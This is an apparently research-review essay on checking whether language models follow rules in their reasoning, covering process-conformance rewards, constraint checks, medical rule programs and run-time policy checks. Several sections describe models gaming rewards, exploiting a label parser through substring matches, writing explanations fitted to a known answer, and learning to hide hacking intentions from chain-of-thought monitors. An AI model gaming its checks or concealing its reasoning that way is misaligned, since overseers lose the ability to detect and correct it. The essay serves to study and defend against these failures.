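GUIDER samples paths because its training data contain only one per case. If somebody has written down every order a procedure allows, a program can compare a trace with all of them. Companies already do this with records of their own work, a practice called conformance checking. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) defines it as comparing recorded behaviour with a reference model of a process, usually a diagram of its steps and the permitted routes between them. The standard technique, alignment, pairs the recorded steps with the permitted route that fits them best.

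Take the driving test booking, and suppose the agent must identify the applicant, look up the applicant's age and knowledge test result in either order, and then book. An agent looks up the test result, books, and only then looks up the age. The best alignment has five moves:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | identify | test result | (nothing) | book | age |
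| Procedure | identify | test result | age | book | (nothing) |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total cost is 2, one for the age lookup missing before the booking and one for the extra lookup after it. To get a score between 0 and 1, the program divides by the cost if no steps matched at all, here four agent steps plus four procedure steps:

*fitness = 1 − cost / worst possible cost = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75*

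An agent that never looked up the age would have a cost of 1 out of 7 and a fitness of 0.86. This agent scores better than the late agent because a late step counts as two deviations and a missing step as one. Developers can change this by assigning different costs to different moves. If extra steps have a cost of zero, both agents score 0.75.

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapted alignment to mathematical reasoning. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, solved each problem once. DeepSeek-V3.2 then labelled every step of the teacher's and the student's solutions with one of 20 activities, such as "apply theorem" or "check validity". An algorithm turned the student's sequence of activities into a small process model, and a program aligned the teacher's sequence with it.

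The reward combines fitness, which falls when the student leaves out the teacher's steps, with precision, which falls when the student's process model allows steps that the teacher did not take:

*reward = 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision)*

One solution had a fitness of 0.78 and a precision of 0.20, and received a reward of 0.32. Another solution to the same problem had a fitness of 0.54 and a precision of 0.67, and received 0.60. The formula therefore favours solutions that balance the two measures. Training on fitness alone made solutions longer, and training on precision alone made them shorter.

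Lee and colleagues added this reward, without a gate, to the usual reward for right answers. They tried it with four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 19.4% on five mathematics tests before this training. RLOO and GSPO, like GRPO, compare several answers to the same question.

| Algorithm | Without the alignment reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 20.4% | 21.6% |
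| GRPO | 19.9% | 22.5% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 30.7% |

The paper reports an average of 32.5% for GSPO with the alignment reward, but that average includes two tests that the other trained models' averages leave out. The table uses the same five tests for every model. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss with PPO to its greater sensitivity to sparse rewards. But all of that loss comes from a 30-question Korean university entrance exam, on which the score fell from 11 right answers to 7. The average on the other four tests rose. More than half of the GSPO gain comes from the same exam, where the score rose from 5 to 16, so both results depend heavily on a few questions.

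The activity labels record what kind of step the model took but not its content, so a model that misapplies a theorem gets the same label as one that applies it properly. This may explain why a smaller student's results barely changed when Lee and colleagues replaced a teacher that solved 94% of problems with one that solved 68%. The reward seems to teach the general structure of a solution. Replacing the model that labelled the steps also made little difference, but the researchers don't report comparing the labels with human ones.

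Using a single teacher solution per problem also reintroduces the difficulty of multiple valid paths, because a valid solution with a different structure gets a lower reward. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, taking the reference from a written procedure, such as the steps a credit analyst follows to assess a loan. This would remove the need for a teacher solution, but a model would still have to label the steps unless the trace already included their names, as the risk-of-bias traces do.

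### Forbidding violations instead of prescribing steps

A program can also accept any trace that breaks no rules, whatever path it takes. Developers of tutoring software have long debated this approach. *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* (Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin, 2003) compares two kinds of tutor. A model-tracing tutor compares each of the student's steps with the correct next steps and common mistakes that its rules generate. A constraint-based tutor has a list of conditions that every correct solution must meet.

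Each constraint has a relevance condition, which determines when the constraint applies, and a satisfaction condition, which determines what must then be true. For example, if a student knows two angles of a triangle and has calculated the third, the third must equal 180 degrees minus the other two. The student can reach that number by any method.

A model-tracing tutor treats any step that matches none of its rules as wrong, so gaps in the rules make it reject good work. A constraint-based tutor accepts any solution that violates no constraint, an approach Mitrovic and colleagues describe as "innocent until proven guilty", so missing constraints make it accept bad work.

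Constraints can apply even where guidelines recommend different paths. NICE tells doctors not to rule out an acute coronary syndrome because of a normal electrocardiogram, and not to use natriuretic peptides, a group of hormones measured in the blood, to diagnose one. The Brazilian guideline also says that a normal electrocardiogram does not exclude the syndrome, and it advises against using one of these peptides to detect heart damage. A verifier could enforce both prohibitions without choosing between the guidelines if the trace records conclusions and reasons in machine-readable form.

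*A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms* (Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, 2005) shows why that proviso matters. The researchers built both kinds of tutor for statistical hypothesis testing, where the final answer is only whether to reject a hypothesis. A constraint could check that answer but could not help a student who got it wrong, so they had to make students enter their intermediate results. A bare risk-of-bias rating has the same limitation.

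Constraints can also express order. One in their tutor required students to state their hypotheses before generating a sample. But constraints do not guarantee that a tutor will accept every good solution. When the researchers tried SQL-Tutor, which compares database queries with a stored ideal solution, it tried to correct errors that did not exist. Mitrovic and Ohlsson disputed many of the study's conclusions, which the researchers defended in *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors* (Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal).

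The driving test booking shows how the methods differ. Suppose the stored reference path is identify, age, test result, book. Under the constraints, an agent can book only after looking up both the age and the test result.

| What the agent does | Deviations from the reference path | Deviations from the full procedure | Constraints violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, test result, age, book | 2 | 0 | 0 |
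| Identify, test result, book, age | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Identify, age, test result, address, book | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identify, then stop | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing the reasoning steps with a single path suits procedures that fix every step, such as the risk-of-bias questions. Aligning them with a full process model suits procedures that require certain steps but allow several orders, as long as somebody can list the permitted routes. In the puzzle experiments, a solver listed them by finding all the preferred moves at each state. Checking the steps against constraints suits procedures that mainly limit what an agent may do, such as a shop's rules on cancellations, where an unneeded address lookup does no harm.

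The main risk of using constraints as a training reward is that an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, as the last row of the table shows. A developer would have to combine them with an outcome reward or add constraints that require the necessary steps. For a shop's agent, the constraints could forbid cancellations without a status lookup and the customer's consent, while the outcome reward would depend on whether the agent resolved the request.

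## Can a model pass the checks without reasoning by the rules?

A verifier that compares every step label with a reference is harder to satisfy than a list of prohibitions, because doing nothing earns no reward. But it checks only what the model wrote, so a trace can pass even if the model chose the rating first, wrote the most common labels out of habit, invented its explanations or exploited the program that reads the labels.

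### Choosing the answer first

Suppose a model skims the report of the Crohn disease trial, judges that the study seems careful and chooses "low". Only one combination of randomisation labels leads to "low", so the model can work backwards and write *reported*, *random*, *unpredictable* and *none* without looking for evidence. If the reviewers also chose "low" and the reference labels imply their rating, all four labels match. For low-risk trials, the label score therefore adds almost no information to the reward for the answer. It adds more for "high" and "moderate", which follow from several combinations, but most of RoBBR's test examples have a low rating.

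One way to test whether a model decides first and justifies afterwards is to stop it before it writes the first label and ask for the rating. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model trained to imitate a larger model's medical reasoning, and also asked for an answer after each part of the trace. Before any reasoning, the trained model's probability for its answer was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the same model before training. The trained model also settled on an answer later. Jiang and colleagues therefore rejected the simple explanation that it had learned to decide first and justify afterwards.

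A confident early answer would not prove that the later reasoning has no effect, because a model can guess well and still revise the guess when it finds contrary evidence. A more direct test is to change a label and see whether the answer changes with it. Coherence measures only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. To count reasoning as faithful, the benchmark *RFEval* (2026) also requires that altering the reasoning affects what comes next.

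*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the second kind of test on 12 language models. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false items, and a fixed formula turns the checklist into a grade. The researchers changed entries in the checklist, gave it back to the model with the student's answer and asked for the grade again. The formula determines the correct grade for both the original and the edited checklist, just as the decision rule determines the rating for any set of risk-of-bias labels. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

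| Task | What the researchers edited | Answer followed the model's own version | Answer followed both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of the variables | 46% | 23% |

Some failures are mistakes in applying the formula, but these cannot explain the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on the programming task. Its answer followed its own record in 74% of cases but both versions in only 16%. The model could work out the output from the program itself, so it had little need for the record. In chemistry, where it needed the checklist to calculate the grade, the share fell only from 83% to 70%.

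The models also followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for a reviewer who corrects a label and expects the rating to change. Stronger instructions helped little, but training the models to prefer answers that followed the edited version helped substantially. Somov and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning and did not test models trained with rule-based step rewards, so such models could do better.

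For the Crohn trial, a researcher could change *unpredictable* to *predictable*, rewrite the explanation to match, and let the model continue. A rating of "moderate" would show that the answer depends on the label. Pronesti and colleagues report coherence but no test of this kind.

Even then, the label might not depend on the trial report. To test this, the researcher could edit the report so that investigators assigned patients alternately instead of using a computer-generated sequence. The second label should change to *non-random* and the rating to "high". Changing the hospital's name should change neither. Shen and colleagues' altered patient cases are a similar test. When the action should have changed, MedGuideX passed only about half the time.

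### Learning the common labels

A model can also score well by ignoring the trial report and writing the most common label. If 10 of 100 trials have a suspicious baseline imbalance, a model that always writes *none* gets 90 labels right but misses all 10 imbalances.

GRPO may not correct this habit. If all 16 traces in a group say *none*, they all get the same score for that step, and subtracting the group's average removes it from the advantage. So the model gets no signal from the label check, even on a trial where the reference is *likely*. The reward for the final answer can still discourage the habit, but only if the traces reach different ratings.

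Comparing label frequencies with the references would expose a model that never writes *likely*, but not one that writes it for ten trials chosen at random, since the frequencies match exactly. On average, that second model would get 82 labels right but find only one of the ten problem trials. Developers should measure accuracy separately for each label. They should also train a copy that is given the question and the definition of the bias but not the trial report, to measure how accurate it can be without reading the evidence.

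### Explanations that nothing scores

Pronesti and colleagues prompt the model to write its thoughts at each step before giving the label. Their program does not score these thoughts, but GRPO's single advantage still applies to them. If a model invents a random number table for a trial that used a computer and then correctly writes *random*, training reinforces the invention along with the label.

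Jiang and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers more accurate while making its reasoning less accurate. They trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions that a larger DeepSeek model had written for medical exam questions. Training raised the model's accuracy on test questions from 74.7% to 84.1%, counting the most common of 64 answers to each question. But a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, found factual errors in 50.3% of its reasoning steps after training, up from 30.6% before.

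Two clinical experts then labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found that the error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8% after training, and the other found a rise from 23.7% to 36.6%. Even on questions where both the original and the trained model chose the right option, the error rate measured by the judge rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The trained model hedged about as often as the original, so readers could not tell from its tone that it was making more errors.

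Part of the increase in errors came from explanations written to fit a known answer. The DeepSeek model had been given the correct option before it wrote 4.3% of the training traces. Without those traces, errors on a 500-question subset rose by 11.8 points instead of 16.0. All of Llama's reference traces in the risk-of-bias data were also written to fit a known answer, so a developer who trained a model to imitate them in full would teach it to write such explanations.

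Jiang and colleagues studied imitation, not rule-based rewards, and errors did not rise in every case. They fell slightly on school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. Errors also decreased for Mistral-7B, a weaker model that had more to learn about the medical questions. The researchers conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer does little to constrain a long explanation. Four step labels constrain an explanation more than a single exam answer does, but they leave most of its sentences unchecked.

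To find out whether this happens with step rewards, clinical trial experts would have to compare each claim in the unscored text with the trial report. They should not know whether the model was trained on step rewards or on an outcome reward alone.

### Exploiting the parser

The parser, the part of the verifier that finds the labels in the text, can systematically reward wrong labels if it is carelessly written. In three of the four randomisation steps, one permitted label contains the other: *not_reported* contains *reported*, *non_random* contains *random*, and *unpredictable* contains *predictable*. If the parser only checked whether the reference label appeared in the model's answer, the longer label would always pass. A model could write *not_reported*, *non_random* and *unpredictable* for every trial and get full credit for those steps.

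The same weakness would affect 18 of the 30 steps across the nine domains. Pronesti and colleagues do not describe how their parser matches labels, but their model's high coherence suggests it did not learn this trick. *Not reported* always implies "moderate" under the randomisation rule, so using it everywhere would contradict most of the other ratings.

Other parsers might accept an answer that lists every permitted label, or count a repeated step twice. Developers can look for these faults by rescoring traces with a second, stricter parser and reading the ones that score lower. They should repeat this during training.

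### Do fixed rules remove reward hacking?

Pronesti and colleagues write that rule-based checks remove the opportunities for reward hacking "inherent in neural process rewards". This is reasonable as a narrow claim about learned judges, which may give higher scores to confident or elaborate reasoning, while a program that compares two labels ignores everything else. But a model can also learn to exploit gaps in what the program checks.

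Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on fixed programs that rewarded the wrong behaviour:

- **Writing:** The prompt set a word limit, but the program rewarded only answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging:** The model scored two responses that people liked equally, and the program rewarded a preference for the one from Google's Gemini.
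- **Coding:** The prompt asked for correct code, but the program rewarded code that passed some tests and failed at least one.

Models trained on the faulty rewards showed the unintended behaviour in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. No learned judge scored any of these outputs, so the result shows that a deterministic reward can teach the wrong behaviour very effectively. It does not show how often models find accidental gaps, because Yan and Hewitt built the faults into the rewards deliberately.

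When developers find such a gap, they can at least correct the rule that caused it, which is a more precise fix than they can make to a neural network that gives confident prose higher scores.

### Do valid steps cause right answers?

If a model needed correct steps to produce correct answers, it could not do well for long while faking them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the most promising one and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. The models learned to write out these operations and then the path.

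A program replayed each trace and rejected it if an operation was impossible, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell that was not on the list. It also rejected traces that led to a different path from the one the model gave. By definition, then, a valid trace comes with a legal path. The experiment could still test whether a legal path requires a valid trace.

The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and solutions but paired each maze with the search trace of an unrelated maze. They then trained both kinds of model further with GRPO, using an outcome reward, and tested each model on new mazes of the type it had trained on. The table gives the share of mazes solved and, after the slash, the share of those solutions with a valid trace.

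| Training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% / 98% | 56.2% / 81% |
| Correct traces, then GRPO | 89.6% / 98% | 89.1% / 43% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% / 0% | 89.1% / 0% |
| Swapped traces, then GRPO | 99.5% / 0% | 98.5% / 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did as well as those trained on correct ones, or much better. A model trained on solutions to the loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of those mazes. Writing a trace before the path therefore helped, even when the trace was not a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

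The GRPO results in one way support process rewards. On the mazes with random walls, training with an outcome reward improved the solutions, but the share with valid traces fell by almost half. A developer who wants valid steps therefore cannot rely on an outcome reward to preserve them. The results also undermine the assumption that a model with better answers must have followed better steps.

It is unclear how far this applies to risk of bias. The mazes required traces of thousands of tokens, and one impossible operation made the whole trace invalid, whereas a risk-of-bias rating follows from only three or four labels. Larger models may also use their traces differently, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the mazes.

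The results of Yu and colleagues and the chemistry grading task both suggest that reasoning matters more when a model has no easier way to reach the answer. It is unknown whether a model needs the four labels to rate a trial. Pronesti and colleagues' model did well on CochraneForest even without a reward for correct labels, which suggests that it had other ways to find the rating.

Researchers could borrow a control from the maze experiment by swapping the reference labels between trials with the same rating and repeating the training. The swapped labels would still imply the right answers but would often misdescribe the trials. If accuracy rose just as much as with the original labels, the gain would not have come from reading the trials more accurately.

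### What happens to the evidence for a monitor?

Developers also use reasoning traces for oversight. A monitor, usually another language model, reads a trace for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only if the trace contains such signs, and training can remove them without removing the behaviour.

*CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an early example from OpenAI. A monitor could detect cheating in coding tasks much better by reading the agents' reasoning than by looking only at their actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more of it, the agents learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

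*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google found the same problem by accident. In a small training run separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, the model left about four times as many hacks unmentioned at the end of the run as at the beginning. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout.

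Rule-based step rewards put a different kind of pressure on written reasoning. Suppose a model rates trials by journal prestige instead of by how investigators assigned patients. The next table compares a penalty for admitting this with a reward for correct labels.

| What the model writes | Penalty for admissions | Reward for correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the journal, correct label | Penalised | Full reward |
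| Doesn't mention the journal, correct label | No penalty | Full reward |
| Doesn't mention the journal, wrong label | No penalty | No reward |

Under the penalty, the model can improve its score by not mentioning the journal. The label reward is the same whether or not the model mentions it, so that reward doesn't directly encourage hiding the shortcut, but it doesn't encourage disclosing it either. A fixed list of four questions also has no obvious place for the model to disclose it.

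The difference shrinks when a reference label is wrong. If the label is *random* for a trial that assigned patients by admission date, a model that accurately describes the method will tend to write *non-random* and lose reward. Training then favours explanations that leave out the date, much as a penalty would.

Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that tested part of this distinction and found that reasoning became less transparent when the reward for reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. Wrong reference labels can create that conflict, which accurate labels should avoid. But none of the experiments described here compares a reward for correct step labels with a penalty for admissions and measures what a monitor can detect after each.

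Another option is to reward the model for disclosing what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a method that adds something to the prompt that may influence the answer. A judge model gives the highest reward when the answer shows that influence and the reasoning acknowledges it. It gives zero when the answer shows no influence and the reasoning acknowledges none. By itself, this reward could therefore encourage the influence as well as its disclosure. The method also relies on the kind of learned judge that rule-based verifiers avoid.

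### Scoring a record and leaving the reasoning alone

A developer can reduce the pressure on reasoning by separating it from the labels. The model would first reason without being scored, then fill in a short record with four labels and perhaps a quotation for each. The verifier would receive only the record. Yuan and colleagues' puzzle training similarly scores the moves and not the reasoning before them. Pronesti and colleagues instead put the labels inside the reasoning section, mixed with the model's explanations.

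Separation also makes checking easier. A model may write "this looks random", read further and correct itself, and a checker that treats every sentence as a conclusion would penalise the tentative remark. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a suspected problem with verifying every factual claim in a model's reasoning, which was expensive and gave inconsistent results. Leaving the reasoning unscored worked well on one factual benchmark but brought only marginal gains on two others. The paper's later experiments score a summary of the reasoning.

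A monitor can compare a separate record with the model's free reasoning. If the free reasoning describes investigators assigning patients by date but the record lists the assignment as *random*, the contradiction is worth investigating. But the developer should not penalise such contradictions in training, because the model could then remove them by leaving the date out of its reasoning.

Training can still change the reasoning even when the reasoning isn't scored. GRPO normally applies the record's advantage to the whole response, including the reasoning. A developer could restrict the update to the words of the record, but the same network generates both parts, so training on the record can still affect the reasoning.

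In experiments by Yan and Hewitt, a monitor reading models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model exploited the reward, even though the rewards scored only the output. On the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then exceeded it, sometimes by a factor of three. On the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A risk-of-bias model trained on faulty labels might likewise recite Cochrane's criteria in its reasoning and then write whatever label the program rewards.

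Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more informative by telling the model what the reward favoured. They gave another language model examples of outputs and their rewards, and asked it to describe the pattern. They then repeated the training from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The monitor flagged 85% of exploits, up from 18%, but on the judging task it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models.

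A developer using a rule-based verifier could put the actual rules in the prompt without needing another model to infer them. But the written rules would not show a fault in the parser or a pattern of wrong reference labels. A description inferred from the rewards might reveal these problems, so it could be useful even when the developer already has the code.

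## If a program can run the rules, why train a model to follow them?

A program checks whether a model's rating is coherent by working out the rating that the model's labels imply, so it could simply return that rating. Pronesti and colleagues trained a model until about 90% of its ratings were coherent, but a program applying the five-line rule to the same labels is coherent every time, with almost no computation. The same objection applies wherever somebody has written a decision rule as code. The model only needs to read the case, and asking it to apply the rule as well adds a source of error.

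### Letting the program decide

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system called MedDEx on this principle. It handles a patient in three stages:

1. A language model reads the medical record and fills in the facts that the guideline asks about, choosing from permitted values. If a value has to be calculated, the model only extracts the evidence for it.
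2. A program calculates those values and follows the guideline's decision graph to one or more permitted recommendations.
3. The model writes the answer, using the part of the guideline that the program selected.

In one example, a surgeon removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. Doctors stage lung cancer by the tumour's size and local spread (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M). The program turns the extracted facts into the stage T1b, N1, M0, then goes through nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. The five for metastatic disease don't apply, but the sixth, treatment after curative surgery, does. The model then recommends at least three years of the drug osimertinib, as the patient's clinician did.

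GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules as code. The researchers checked the code's structure, tested it on examples based on the guidelines, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. They note that these checks do not replace independent clinical validation.

They tested MedDEx on MedGUIDE and two other benchmarks. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases, each with the guideline that applies to it. LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer cases, in Chinese and English, with the plans clinicians wrote. Every method received the same guideline knowledge. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, and its middle column shows the best of six methods in which the model applies the guideline itself.

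| Test | Single prompt | Best method without a rule program | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the guideline's conclusion | 83.17% | 83.71% | 96.29% |
| MedGUIDE, correct option | 68.77% | 69.36% | 69.70% |
| LungCURE, exact stage, Chinese | 2.3% | 12.8% | 30.3% |
| LungCURE, exact stage, English | 3.4% | 10.9% | 31.9% |

On MEGA-CDP, the program removed more than three quarters of the disagreements with the guideline. However, its rules came from the same decision trees that supply the reference conclusions, so a mistake in a tree would not show up as a disagreement.

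On MedGUIDE, the program may leave several options, and the model has to choose among them. MedDEx needed 2.0 model calls per case, compared with 20.7 for the runner-up, in which several copies of the model discuss the case as specialists. But a single prompt needed one call and scored within a point of both, so running the rules gained little on this benchmark.

### How much of the error comes from reading?

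The staging results are poor even though code does the calculation. To find out why, Lu and colleagues tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the English cases. MedDEx got T right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%, but all three in only 27%, close to the roughly 25% expected if the errors were independent. When the model worked out the stage itself, it got all three right in 8% of cases.

The program always gives the same stage for the same evidence, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the model misreading the record. The researchers don't report how often the extracted evidence was correct, so faults in the staging code may also contribute.

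In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers kept the program that selects the treatment scenario unchanged and made its input progressively worse. They counted how often it selected the scenario implied by the clinician's plan.

| Input to the program | Matching scenario |
|---|---|
| Full MedDEx input | 67.0% |
| The same, but the model works out the stage | 65.3% |
| No separate model call for staging either | 54.5% |
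| A free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model | 24.7% |

The same rules were right in either two thirds or one quarter of cases, depending on how the model read and recorded the facts. When the program received the benchmark's reference stages, it matched 79.9% of the plans, so staging errors seem to account for about 13 percentage points of the mismatches. The remaining mismatches could come from other misread facts, clinicians who departed from the guideline, or the keyword search that inferred the scenario from each plan.

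Applying the rules was also hard for this model. Given the same patient facts and reference stages, it matched at most 59.5% of the plans, even with the guideline's entry rules in its prompt. It matched 58.3% when asked to reason step by step, and adding nine worked examples lowered the result to 35.4%. The program's 20-point advantage is good evidence for having a program run the rules when the model is a small one from 2024. A stronger model might apply nine short rules almost perfectly, but the experiment doesn't test one.

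### When the rules are not available

MedDEx needs an encoded guideline for every case. A trained model can answer without one, which helps because many recommendations have no encoded version and, for a patient with an undiagnosed illness, nobody may know yet which guideline applies.

There is some evidence that training helps when no guideline is supplied. Shen and colleagues trained a model that gained 5.6 points on medical benchmarks that did not supply one. Without training, giving the model retrieved guideline passages added only 0.8 points, as did giving it three examples. The researchers did not compare training with a system that finds the right function and runs it.

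Bhatt and Zitnik's model also works without a guideline at decision time, and it scored 82.5 on MedGUIDE, compared with 69.7 for MedDEx. The scores aren't directly comparable because Bhatt and Zitnik's model was larger, had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, and received a weighted score on a held-out set. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to choose among options that the rules leave open.

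A model trained to follow rules might also get better at following new guidelines. Shen and colleagues found such a gain on guidelines kept out of training, but the model had the relevant passage in its prompt. They did not test a program compiled from that passage, which would be the natural comparison.

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) write in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* that "the goal is not to replace a calculator". They focus on exceptions that doctors make without writing a rule, such as adjusting a severity score because of a patient's chronic disease. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate worked calculations for intensive care patients, some of which included exceptions. The model applied the exceptions almost perfectly, even for unfamiliar diagnosis codes from familiar groups. But the researchers simulated the doctors' corrections, so it is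 unclear how well the method would handle real ones, which may be inconsistent.

Their work also includes a problem that neither code nor training on rules solves. One definition of sepsis depends on how much a patient's organ failure score rises over time. To give an early warning, a system has to forecast the next day's measurements before applying the definition, and every model they tested did worse when it had to forecast.

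### When facts are missing or contradictory

A program can often determine whether a fact missing from a record matters. Incomplete records are therefore a weaker reason to train a model than they may seem, even though a model can use judgement where a program would stop.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for two points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 count for one each. A score of two or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if it isn't known whether they have diabetes. If high blood pressure is the only known risk factor and diabetes is the only unknown, the score could be 1 or 2, so the risk level can't be determined.

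A program can find out whether an incomplete case can be decided by calculating the lowest and highest possible scores. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the decision is settled. The eight language models in the study were nearly perfect on complete cases, but with a plain prompt, they recognized cases that could not be settled only 11 to 64% of the time. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 102 of the 125 wrong answers came from assuming a plausible value for something the case didn't mention.

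The same method works for risk of bias. If a trial's labels are *reported*, *random* and *predictable*, the encoded rule gives "moderate" whether or not the groups differed at baseline. If the third label is instead *unpredictable*, the baseline label determines whether the rating is "low" or "high", and a program can flag that label as essential.

This only works if the reading model marks a fact as unknown. MedDEx allows that for four kinds of fact, including whether the tumour has a mutation that a drug can target. But its rules for metastatic disease first check for such a mutation and send patients without one to later branches. The program would therefore handle an untested patient like one who tested negative, although it can pass the unknown status to the writing model. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that withholds a decision.

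Once a system finds that a fact is essential, it still has to decide what to do about it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for one more fact from passing the case to a clinician. Training could help a model make that choice, but the evidence is mixed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), training with an outcome reward sometimes raised the average reward while agents gathered less evidence. Rewards for intermediate steps helped in one comparison on diagnostics. Overall, reinforcement learning did not reliably improve on a model already trained on good examples.

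Contradictory facts are harder for a program to detect, because the model that reads the case may pass on only one of them. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax cases with inserted contradictions. The four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of these cases. In 63 to 76%, they gave the answer to the original case without indicating that anything was wrong. If a model extracted facts in the same way, the program would receive a consistent but arbitrary version of the case.

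### Does reading need training?

Reading causes so much of the remaining error that it is an obvious target for training, but it can be improved in other ways too. *SIFTING* (Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2026) determined the T category of lung tumours from 130 radiology reports. Its system goes through each report sentence by sentence and gives the model narrow questions, such as whether the tumour has invaded the chest wall. The model can only choose a listed option, quote the report exactly or write a value in a fixed format. The overall category is the highest one that any confirmed finding supports.

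Splitting up the task this way raised the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B from 68% with a single prompt to 90%, without any training. With a single prompt, GPT-5 reached 92% and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 55%. A developer can therefore improve reading by using a better model or by splitting up the task. Splitting required a median of 126 model tasks per report, so training a small model may still be worthwhile where speed or cost matters.

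Other researchers have trained models to extract facts. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model did significantly better than older rule-based software. *MedRepBench* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to extract test results from medical reports. The reward is recall, the share of reference entries that the model recovers, averaged over five fields such as the value and the unit. Recall doesn't penalise invented entries, so a developer would need another check for those.

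Labeling risk of bias also requires extraction, because the model has to find in the paper how investigators assigned patients. In the experiment by Pronesti and colleagues, most of the gain from step rewards came from scoring these labels. It is therefore plausible that the useful part of their reward taught the model to read trials, which it would have to do even if a program applied the rule.

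### Checking while the model works

A developer can also let the model decide but check its work before anyone relies on it. If the check fails, the system can reject the answer, have the model try again, or refer the case to a person.

The system in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) does the first two. Claude Opus 4.7 turns a written policy into programs that check whether it is followed. While another model works on a task, the system extracts the facts the programs need from the partial trace or the tool calls. It checks any tool call that would change data before the call runs. If a program finds a violation, the system sends the model an explanation and lets it continue from that point. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution".

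They tested this with Qwen3-30B on the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, in a version where the agent gets the customer's information at the start.

| Checks | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules inferred from failed runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus a check that the agent has made every call the task needs | 87.7% |

Checking at run time clearly helped, and the full set of checks used slightly fewer tokens than the model alone. But the written policy accounts for only ten of the 55 points gained. Some of the later rules encoded benchmark requirements that were not in the policy. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. The final check also relies on a small language model to work out which calls the task needs.

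Strict checks can also block acceptable actions. On a set of safety tests, the share of safe behaviour rose from 49% to 72%, but stricter checking also made agents less helpful on some tasks they could have completed safely.

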